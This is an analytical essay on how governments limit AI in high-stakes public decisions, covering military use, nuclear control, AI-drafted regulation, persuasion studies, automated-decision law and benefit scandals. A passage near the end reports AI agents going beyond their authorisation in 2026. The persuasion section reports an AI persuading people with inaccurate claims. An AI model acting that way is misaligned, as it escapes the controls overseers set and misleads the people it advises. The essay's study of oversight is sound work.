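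On 27 February, after the negotiations failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. A month later, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was still deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was using it in its bombing campaign in Iran.

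The courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the broad measures against Anthropic were illegal. She found that officials had wanted to punish the company for its criticism and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a separate procurement law. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts, MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. Anthropic was weighing its options after the appeal, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

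The appeals court majority noted that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and accepted the Pentagon's worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". A limit inside a model can therefore bind even a very powerful customer, but the customer may drop the model because of it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Rival suppliers may conclude that it is safer to offer models with fewer limits.

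The Pentagon still has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but they did not choose Anthropic to decide what the military may do. The dispute is therefore mainly about who should set the limits, and it provides little evidence about how carefully officers check what Claude tells them.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

One of the shortest limits on AI covers the decision with the highest stakes, the use of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision and to develop military AI prudently. Their agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it does not define "control" or set up inspections.

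It also doesn't restrict AI in most of the steps leading to that decision. An AI system could analyse satellite data, judge whether an attack was under way and rank the possible responses before a president chose one. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which might leave a president ten minutes or less to decide. The system could then have most of the real authority over a decision that was formally the president's alone. The American government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further on paper, promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those that carry it out.

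Neither country can easily check the other's compliance. Satellite photographs of missile silos don't show whether software or an officer evaluated a warning. An inspector who watched a demonstration would not know whether the same software ran the next day, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival read the code. The promise depends mainly on self-interest, since neither leader wants a machine to start a war. That interest is strong, but it is more likely to keep the final decision under human control than the analysis beforehand.

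A Soviet case supports the first prediction. In September 1983 an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He did not defer to the system, even though the stakes were high and he had only minutes to decide. But he also had an independent reason to doubt the warning, because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. An officer would find that judgement harder to make if the system had been right for twenty years and could produce an explanation of why an enemy might begin with five.

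### Regulations drafted or cut with AI

Regulators rarely have to act within minutes to keep up with an enemy, so they should have time to check AI's work. But in 2025 and 2026, American officials set targets that took away much of that time.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk initially led, built an AI tool to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. In a presentation, DOGE estimated that removing 100,000 rules would normally take 3.6 million hours of work and that the tool would save 93 percent of that time, according to *DOGE Builds AI Tool*, a Washington Post report by Natanson and colleagues (2025). That would cut the human work on each rule from 36 hours to about two and a half. DOGE claimed that the tool had already completed decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, or more than 100 every working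 day.

At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), an AI tool recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers were to review the suggestions and agency staff were to make the final decision, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", and employees who disagreed had to write their reasons in a spreadsheet, so keeping a rule took more effort than removing it.

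One HUD employee who knew the law found several errors in which the tool had misread the wording and wrongly flagged rules as going beyond the law. This is a small success for human review, but it is unknown how many other errors went unnoticed. A HUD spokesperson told the Post in 2025 that the department had made no final decisions on using AI to cut rules. A source familiar with the documents later told FedScoop that they did not show whether any housing rule had been removed because of the tool. The Post could not confirm DOGE's claim that AI had written all the deregulations at another agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

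Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* argues that federal procurement law undermines reasoned decisions by agencies. It reports that the tool's creator was a third-year economics undergraduate. His inexperience made review by housing lawyers more important, though it does not prove that the tool was bad.

The Transportation Department planned to have Google's Gemini draft new rules, not just make recommendations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write one. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. A presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. One employee understood that staff would be left to "proofread this machine product".

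In a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but apparently lacked the regulatory text. An expert would notice that gap immediately, but a wrong threshold for pipeline pressure in an otherwise complete document could be much harder to spot. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. It had used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not published the rule when ProPublica reported on it, so outsiders could not check what staff had changed in the draft.

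AI can also affect a rule by sorting what officials read. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether public comments support, oppose or are neutral about a proposal, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If a similar tool labeled an engineer's warning about train brakes "neutral", an official might never see it. The drafting also extends beyond transport. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

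The United Arab Emirates has the broadest plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to develop an AI system that would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, and suggest changes. The government expected the system to speed up law-making by as much as 70 percent. Officials have published much more about these goals than about who corrects the drafts, so there is no useful public count of errors.

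In these cases the possible harm was large but distant. A weak railway rule might cause no accident for ten years, while a manager can see today which department has cut the fewest rules. Officials may therefore respond more to a deadline than to the risk of a derailment.

### Whether AI can talk officials round

Even an official with time to check advice may have to weigh it from an unusually persuasive source. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on attitudes, people in Britain rated a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person without knowing which, then rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for an average of eight paid hours.

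| Persuader | Average shift in attitude, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

These shifts are relative to a chat about a neutral subject. The unrestricted AI wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed and shortened its replies. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

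In the fourth experiment, AI also beat professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, against 6.6 pence for the fundraisers.

These results may not carry over to ministers. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about decisions that cost them nothing or at most £1, whereas a minister has staff, opponents and a record to defend. A minister would also know that the adviser was an AI system, and might read a paper it wrote instead of chatting with it. Knowing more about the issue protected participants only a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

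AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. This fading is reassuring for an election next year, but less so for a cabinet that votes the same afternoon on selling a port. Ministers might also consult an AI adviser every day, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

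The researchers had told the AI to persuade. A government would presumably not ask this of its adviser, but a supplier or an aide who controls the instructions could quietly do so. Capping the length of an adviser's submissions might help, since the AI did no better than coached debaters when the researchers limited both its speed and its length. The experiment cannot show which limit mattered more.

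### Cases that never reach the press

News coverage can make limits seem to fail more often than they do, because reporters are more likely to cover a leaked account of 20-second approvals than an officer who spends an afternoon on a target and rejects it. Suppose that limits hold in 90 of 100 high-stakes uses of AI, and that reporters learn of five of the ten failures but only two of the 90 successes. Five of the seven known cases would then be failures, so a reader would put the failure rate at 71 percent when it is actually 10 percent.

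The published cases therefore make the second prediction look stronger than it may be. Cases in which an official approved good advice without reading it are also missing, because they cause no scandal. Governments are also more willing to announce that people remain in control than to release the records that would prove it. Counting cases cannot correct for all of these biases at once.

The experiments, which do not depend on what reporters hear about, give little support to the idea that high stakes alone make people check well. The cases suggest, less firmly, that the pressure to act quickly often comes from managers rather than the problem itself, as at the housing department, which was not under attack. Petrov's case shows that a knowledgeable person can resist a machine in a real emergency, so the second prediction does not always hold either.

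A better test would give experienced analysts old target files or draft rules with planted mistakes, some minor and some potentially deadly. Half of the analysts would have an hour for each file and the rest a minute. If analysts check more carefully when the stakes are higher, they should find more of the deadly mistakes than the minor ones even in a minute, provided both kinds are equally hard to see. If checking depends mainly on time, analysts with an hour should find more mistakes of both kinds, and the seriousness of a mistake should make little difference.

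Records from ordinary work could also help. An army could compare how often officers reject targets when the expected civilian harm is high and when it is low. The Transportation Department could count the substantive corrections staff make to AI drafts of safety rules and of routine rules, and the hours they spend on each. Governments could also record whether officials ever postpone a large decision because they have not finished checking the advice. A council that delays its vote on the clinic for a month to get a second estimate is taking the extra time that a high-stakes decision warrants.

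## Legal limits on automated public decisions and their enforcement

A council may choose to wait a month for a second estimate, and the next council can drop the practice. But a law can make human judgement compulsory. Some laws allow only people to hold certain offices, as Albania's constitution does for its cabinet, but most protect individuals from automated decisions about themselves, such as the refusal of a benefit. Laws of this second kind have existed for almost fifty years, and people have often had to go to court to enforce them.

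### Bans on decisions without a person

France set one of the earliest legal limits on automated public decisions. Its data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any ruling that assesses a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Administrative and private decisions could use such a profile, but not as their sole basis, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). A benefits office, for example, could use a claimant's profile if it also had other grounds for its decision. Forteza's *Amendement no CL104* (2018) kept this distinction between courts and other decision-makers when French lawmakers updated the law forty years later.

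The 1978 law also let people contest the data and the reasoning behind an automated result used against them. A government department needed an opinion from a new 17-member commission before it could run an automated file on people. The department could overrule a negative opinion only with the agreement of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. But if the commission did not answer within two months, or four with an extension, its silence counted as approval, so an overloaded commission could approve a system without examining it.

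The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, uses the weaker French wording for every kind of decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A government that wants to automate benefit decisions can therefore pass a law that allows it.

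An agency might avoid the ban altogether by adding a nominal human step. Suppose a housing office's software rejects 200 applications in a morning and a clerk clicks to confirm each one. Read literally, the ban wouldn't apply, because none of those decisions was solely automated. Europe's data protection regulators reject that reading in their guidance, which requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. But an applicant can't see how long the clerk looked at her file, so she would struggle to prove that nobody really checked it.

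### When a score counts as the decision

A dispute over a loan made the law harder to avoid in this way. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to give her her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

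In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met, and the court found that they all were:

1. *There is a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
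2. *The decision is solely automated.* SCHUFA's software calculated the score from personal data, which is a form of profiling.
3. *It has legal or similarly significant effects.* The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The lender therefore "draws strongly" on the score, which was enough to affect OQ significantly.

The score can therefore count as the decision even when a bank employee signs the refusal. The court also worried that companies could get around the rule by splitting the work. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no detailed explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

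Producing such a score is now forbidden unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court of Justice sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides one, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The ruling is unusual because it depends on how much authority the score had in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. If banks had often ignored low scores, the same score might have counted only as information.

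### What the test would mean for an AI adviser

Article 22 would not cover most of what an AI adviser to a cabinet does, because the article protects people from decisions about them as individuals. A paper on whether to expand a port is not about anyone in particular, and neither is an analysis of whether to close a town's clinic, even though closing it would harm the patients.

The test would matter for a public body that decides about named people, such as a housing panel or a parole board. Suppose an AI adviser with no vote reviews 1,000 housing applications and recommends refusing 100. The panel refuses 97 of those, along with 300 of the 900 that the adviser recommended approving. It has rejected the advice 303 times, so it looks independent. But it refused 97 percent of the applicants with a negative recommendation, and the SCHUFA ruling depended on what happened to people with low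 scores. The adviser's negative recommendations could therefore count as automated decisions, and the panel would probably need a law authorising them.

By this standard, the Polish job centres would very likely count as drawing strongly on their system, because their clerks reportedly changed fewer than one result in a hundred. Kentucky's judges would not, because they rejected about half of the recommendations for lenient bail.

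The test is hard to apply to a public body. The court set no percentage, so nobody knows whether 80 percent would be enough. A panel may also agree with its adviser because the applicants plainly don't qualify, in which case the advice changed nothing. The court also stressed that OQ's case involved three parties. A panel that runs its own system could explain the result to an applicant, and a court might see less need to treat the recommendation as the decision. If an outside supplier keeps the model's workings secret, the panel is in much the same position as OQ's bank.

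### Judges who may use AI but not obey it

American and Chinese courts have allowed judges to use software while telling them not to let it decide. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling that Green criticises, the trial judge had cited a high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, as one reason for refusing probation. The state's Supreme Court accepted this but set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence.

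Reports containing a score must also include written warnings to judges that the company keeps secret how it weighs factors, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The warnings also state that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that it was not designed for sentencing.

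Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused to accept a brief from the company that made the tool. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack insisted that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. It is hard to tell from outside which a judge has done. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin said that, other things being equal, a high score would make a minimum sentence much less likely regardless of the ruling.

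The European Court of Justice relied on what usually happens to people with low scores, while Wisconsin's court relied largely on one judge's statement that he would have given the same sentence without the score. A judge can make that statement sincerely and be wrong. Sentencing records would be a better check, but only if they were used to compare offenders with similar crimes and histories, since those with high scores often have long criminal records.

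China's rule is stricter as written. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bars AI from ever deciding in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI's results only for reference, and they may decline to use AI or stop using it at any time.

But the same document promotes much wider use of AI. It calls for software that recommends similar cases, drafts legal documents and warns when a ruling departs from the usual standard. Its goal is for AI to support the whole judicial process by 2030. A judge who ignores the system's suggestion might then trigger a warning to her superiors, which would make her right to ignore it less useful. The warnings could also expose corrupt rulings, which is one of their stated purposes.

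The document includes no procedure for a defendant who suspects that a judge copied an AI draft. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, China also has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings, though ordinary criminal procedure and data protection rules apply. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must only assist and that judges are responsible, but this does not show whether judges follow the rule.

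### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, focuses on whether the person overseeing a system can overrule it. It applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system safely.

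Biometric identification has a stronger rule, which requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

A provider can meet a design requirement even if nobody uses the required features. The housing office could buy software with a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and its clerk could still confirm 200 rejections in a morning. Another article requires the office to assign the job to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That should rule out the most careless arrangements, but it sets no minimum time per case or share of mistakes the reviewer must catch, so Green's objection that people cannot reliably do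 such checking still applies.

Technical standards were supposed to make the requirements more precise, but the standard on human oversight was still being developed in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but never those that profile individuals. Its list of high-risk uses does not include advising a cabinet on general policy, so a cabinet that used AI for this would not have to provide this kind of oversight.

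### Three failures in public benefits

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts that people didn't owe after officials removed an existing check. From 2015 the government compared welfare payments with annual income figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, so when people did not supply fortnightly figures, software divided the annual total by 26. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year and correctly claim benefits in the second half, when she earned nothing. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight and calculate a debt she didn't owe.

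Before Robodebt, officers looked into such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have risked a binding judgment. The government did not appeal, and it kept using the method in other cases.

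A federal judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission heard evidence linking the debts to suicides. An official investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct.

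In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to automatically accuse people of fraud. The system looked for discrepancies between workers' and employers' records and sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked. It could find against anyone who did not answer within ten days. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit on top of repayment, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

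The state later reviewed its fraud findings and separated those that involved a person from those that did not.

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, though staff may also have handled easier cases. Even so, a system that wrongly accuses people 44 percent of the time has little effective supervision. The state had repaid about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights, and a few months later the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

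From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag risky applications for childcare benefits. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring files. Amnesty International found that the official got no explanation of why the model had chosen them, and so had little to check the score against.

Much of the damage came from how people read the law. A parent who could not prove a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. For example, a missing €300 could create a debt of €12,000. Officials applied this reading for years, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Requiring a human decision would not have helped these families, because people had already made several of the decisions in their cases.

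The government has recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, for a total of at least €1.2 billion. Many families lost homes or jobs that money could not restore. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data, though the fine was in effect a payment from one part of the state to another.

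### A Dutch court stops a system

The law limited another Dutch system, SyRI, before anyone had shown harm on that scale. SyRI combined records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and other subjects to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. A coalition of civil society groups, a trade union and two writers sued.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorizing SyRI, a Dutch government fraud-detection system, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the people it flagged nor the court could check it. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found too few safeguards for such a large intrusion. They did not have to decide whether a risk flag was an automated decision under Article 22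 of the GDPR, because a flag already had a significant effect on someone's private life.

The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. However, the ruling did not forbid all such systems. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### Limits that governments loosened

Governments can also loosen limits by changing the law. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them respond, and offer human review and a way to contest the result. The older, stricter approach remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The government argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged useful automation.

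The new wording is stricter about nominal human steps, because a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". But ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The main change is that a claimant now often has to ask for a person to intervene after the decision, whereas under the old rule the organisation needed an exception before it automated one. Many people who got letters from Robodebt or MiDAS did not know how to respond.

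In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22, with the stated aim of legal certainty. The proposal would set out when automated decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Public bodies would gain little from this contract exception, since they usually grant benefits and permits under a law rather than a contract.

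The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules were due to apply. The rules for stand-alone systems, including AI in law enforcement and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

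The amendment's opening text, on EUR-Lex, cites the late preparation of technical standards. The European Commission said consultations in 2025 had revealed problems with implementation. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted more legal certainty and more consistent application across the EU, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. These concerns are reasonable, because a company can't easily prove that its oversight is effective before there is an agreed way to measure it. The drawback is that a benefits office need not meet the new requirements for another 16 months, though the GDPR still applies.

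Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities have an even later deadline of 2 August 2030, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 111*. A biased benefits system already in use could therefore run for years before Article 14 applied to it.

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10. It told US federal agencies that, by December 2024, they had to follow minimum practices for any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. These practices included testing, human oversight, notice to people harmed by a decision and, where practicable, a way to opt out of the AI and deal with a person instead.

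The Trump administration replaced the earlier memo with M-25-21 in April 2025, saying that agencies needed fewer bureaucratic restrictions and faster adoption. The new memo kept the requirements for testing, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI, but gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, 16 months after the original deadline. It dropped the general requirements to notify people and let them opt out. Losing the notice may weaken the remaining right to appeal, because people can hardly appeal against an AI system's role in a decision if they don't know it had one.

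### Who enforced the limits, and how late

Courts enforced most of the limits that held in these cases, usually years after a system began to affect people.

| Case | Rule that officials or companies had to follow | Who enforced it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A debt needs proof | Federal Court, after the government conceded | 4 years 4 months from launch |
| MiDAS | Due process under the state constitution | Michigan Supreme Court | Almost 9 years from launch |
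| Dutch childcare benefits | Repayment must be proportionate | Highest administrative court | About 6 years from first use of the model |
| SyRI | Right to private life | District Court of The Hague | Over 5 years from its legal basis |
| SCHUFA | Article 22 | EU Court of Justice | 5 years 2 months from OQ's complaint |

MiDAS stopped making fraud findings by itself after about two years, following lawsuits and press coverage, but its victims waited much longer for the right to damages. In the Robodebt case, Deanna Amato sued with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government stopped relying on income averaging alone days before the court declared her debt unlawful.

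Only the SCHUFA case relied on a rule about automation. The other claimants used ordinary legal principles that would also have applied to a careless human official. Specialised regulators were less effective. The data protection commissioner in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint after 19 months, and the Dutch authority issued its fine after the cabinet had resigned.

Most of these cases began with something the system had done to a particular person, such as issuing a debt notice or refusing a loan. If an AI adviser persuades a cabinet to expand the wrong port, nobody receives a letter they can take to court. If the AI tiebreaker on the four-member council voted when there was no tie, the minutes would show it, and a resident could ask a judge to cancel the result. But the councillors would break none of these laws if they stopped reading anything except the AI's analysis.

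## Ways to enforce a limit and to measure influence

No law stops councillors from relying entirely on an AI system's analysis, so a council that wants to prevent this has to build checks into its own procedures and have some way to tell whether they work.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One check is to have each member record a view before the AI's advice appears, so that she can compare the two.

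*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an early test of cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think when an AI advises them. The study showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs. They either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

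| Help from the AI | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a forcing design | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. They didn't lower accuracy overall, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a council that required one might soon drop the rule. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so a short delay may work as well as an early vote. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can also make people perform worse.

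A later experiment used a task closer to government work. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In one of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. In that case, 66.2 percent of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged after seeing it.

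But the people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their own. After that, only 43.2 percent of them were right, against 34.2 percent of those who started with the AI's assessment, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many people had evidently judged correctly at first and then changed their answer. A council could prevent this by counting the first votes as final. A weaker rule would let members change their votes if they named the fact in the analysis that changed their minds.

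An early vote might also make people stubborn. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their main evidence and their confidence before software shows them a language model's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or reinforce a mistaken first view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small analysis of 206 answers from 27 people who initially disagreed with an AI. The more confident they were, the less likely they were to adopt its answer, even after allowing for who was right. Politicians may find it even harder to abandon a position they have announced publicly, so early votes should probably stay private until the final one.

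Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Doctors without AI scored 75 percent. The AI alone scored close to 90 percent, so these doctors lost little accuracy by deferring to it.

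The same trial found that the AI could be influenced too. When doctors decided first, they pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A council that wants an independent opinion from the AI therefore has to hide the members' votes from it as well.

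### A separate vote instead of advice

A council could go further and never show members the AI's view before they vote. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. It combined existing answers from ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than AI advice.

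With two people and one AI, the procedure always produces the majority view of the three, whatever order they vote in. Letting the AI vote only to break ties would therefore lead to the same decisions as letting it vote every time, as long as nobody saw the AI's view beforehand.

The advantage depends on the AI usually being right, as it was 77 percent of the time in these datasets. When the AI was right, separate judgement beat advice by 10.4 points, because people adopted correct advice only 34 percent of the time when it contradicted them. When the AI was wrong, separate judgement did 11.9 points worse than advice. If those two differences stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53 percent. Its accuracy on a council's ties could be that low, and some ties have no correct answer.

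### Reasons for agreeing as well as overruling

When officials must give reasons only for overruling an AI system, agreeing with it is easier. A fairer rule would require reasons either way and would not accept "the system recommended it" as one. For example, a councillor who votes to close a clinic would have to say which costs persuaded her and why they outweigh the patients' longer journeys. Her explanation might reveal that she had read only the AI's summary, and it would give residents specific reasons to dispute.

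If four members each explain 200 votes a year, at ten minutes per vote, the rule takes about 133 hours of their time in total, and they might start copying old explanations. The council could instead draw 20 items at random after the votes and question members about them in public, which would take about 13 hours. Members would not know in advance which votes they would have to defend.

Members can also ask a chatbot to write their reasons, so a good explanation may not be the real one. Relying on a chatbot's reasons is harder when members must answer questions live, particularly if an opponent asks about something the AI's analysis left out.

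### Excluded subjects and technical permissions

A council can keep an AI system away from its most serious decisions by excluding some subjects altogether. This helps where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and it doesn't depend on members being careful every time. The clerk would enforce the exclusion by sorting the agenda before the system received any papers and withholding everything about excluded items.

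Politicians can still disguise a motion on an excluded subject. One answer is to exclude the whole motion if any part affects an excluded subject, and to let any single member demand this. Members could then easily abuse the rule to exclude motions on other subjects, but the only harm would be that people decide those motions without the AI.

Technical permissions control what an AI system can do, regardless of its instructions. An agent that prepares payments might have a login that lets it draft them but not send them. A separate program could block any payment that two named officials had not approved. If an AI may vote only to break ties, the voting software could reject its vote unless the human votes already recorded were tied.

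In 2026, AI agents went beyond what they were authorised to do, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A written instruction to stay within a task is therefore not enough for an agent that can operate other software.

Permissions matter much less for an adviser that only produces text. Restricting its access can keep confidential bids out of its analysis but can't stop a minister from believing a bad forecast. Permissions on agents also tend to fail because of ordinary office habits. A clerk may lend the agent her own login to finish a job, or the office may add permissions for one project and forget to remove them. Permissions that expire automatically would reduce the second problem, though they might make staff more likely to lend their logins.

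### Logs and rival advice

A useful log would record the version of the model, its instructions, the documents it received and everything it wrote. An auditor could use it to check whether someone had changed the instructions the night before the clinic vote. If the instructions must stay secret for a while, the operator can publish a hash of them, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one word of the file produces a different code, so the auditor could later check whether the instructions had changed since the hash was published.

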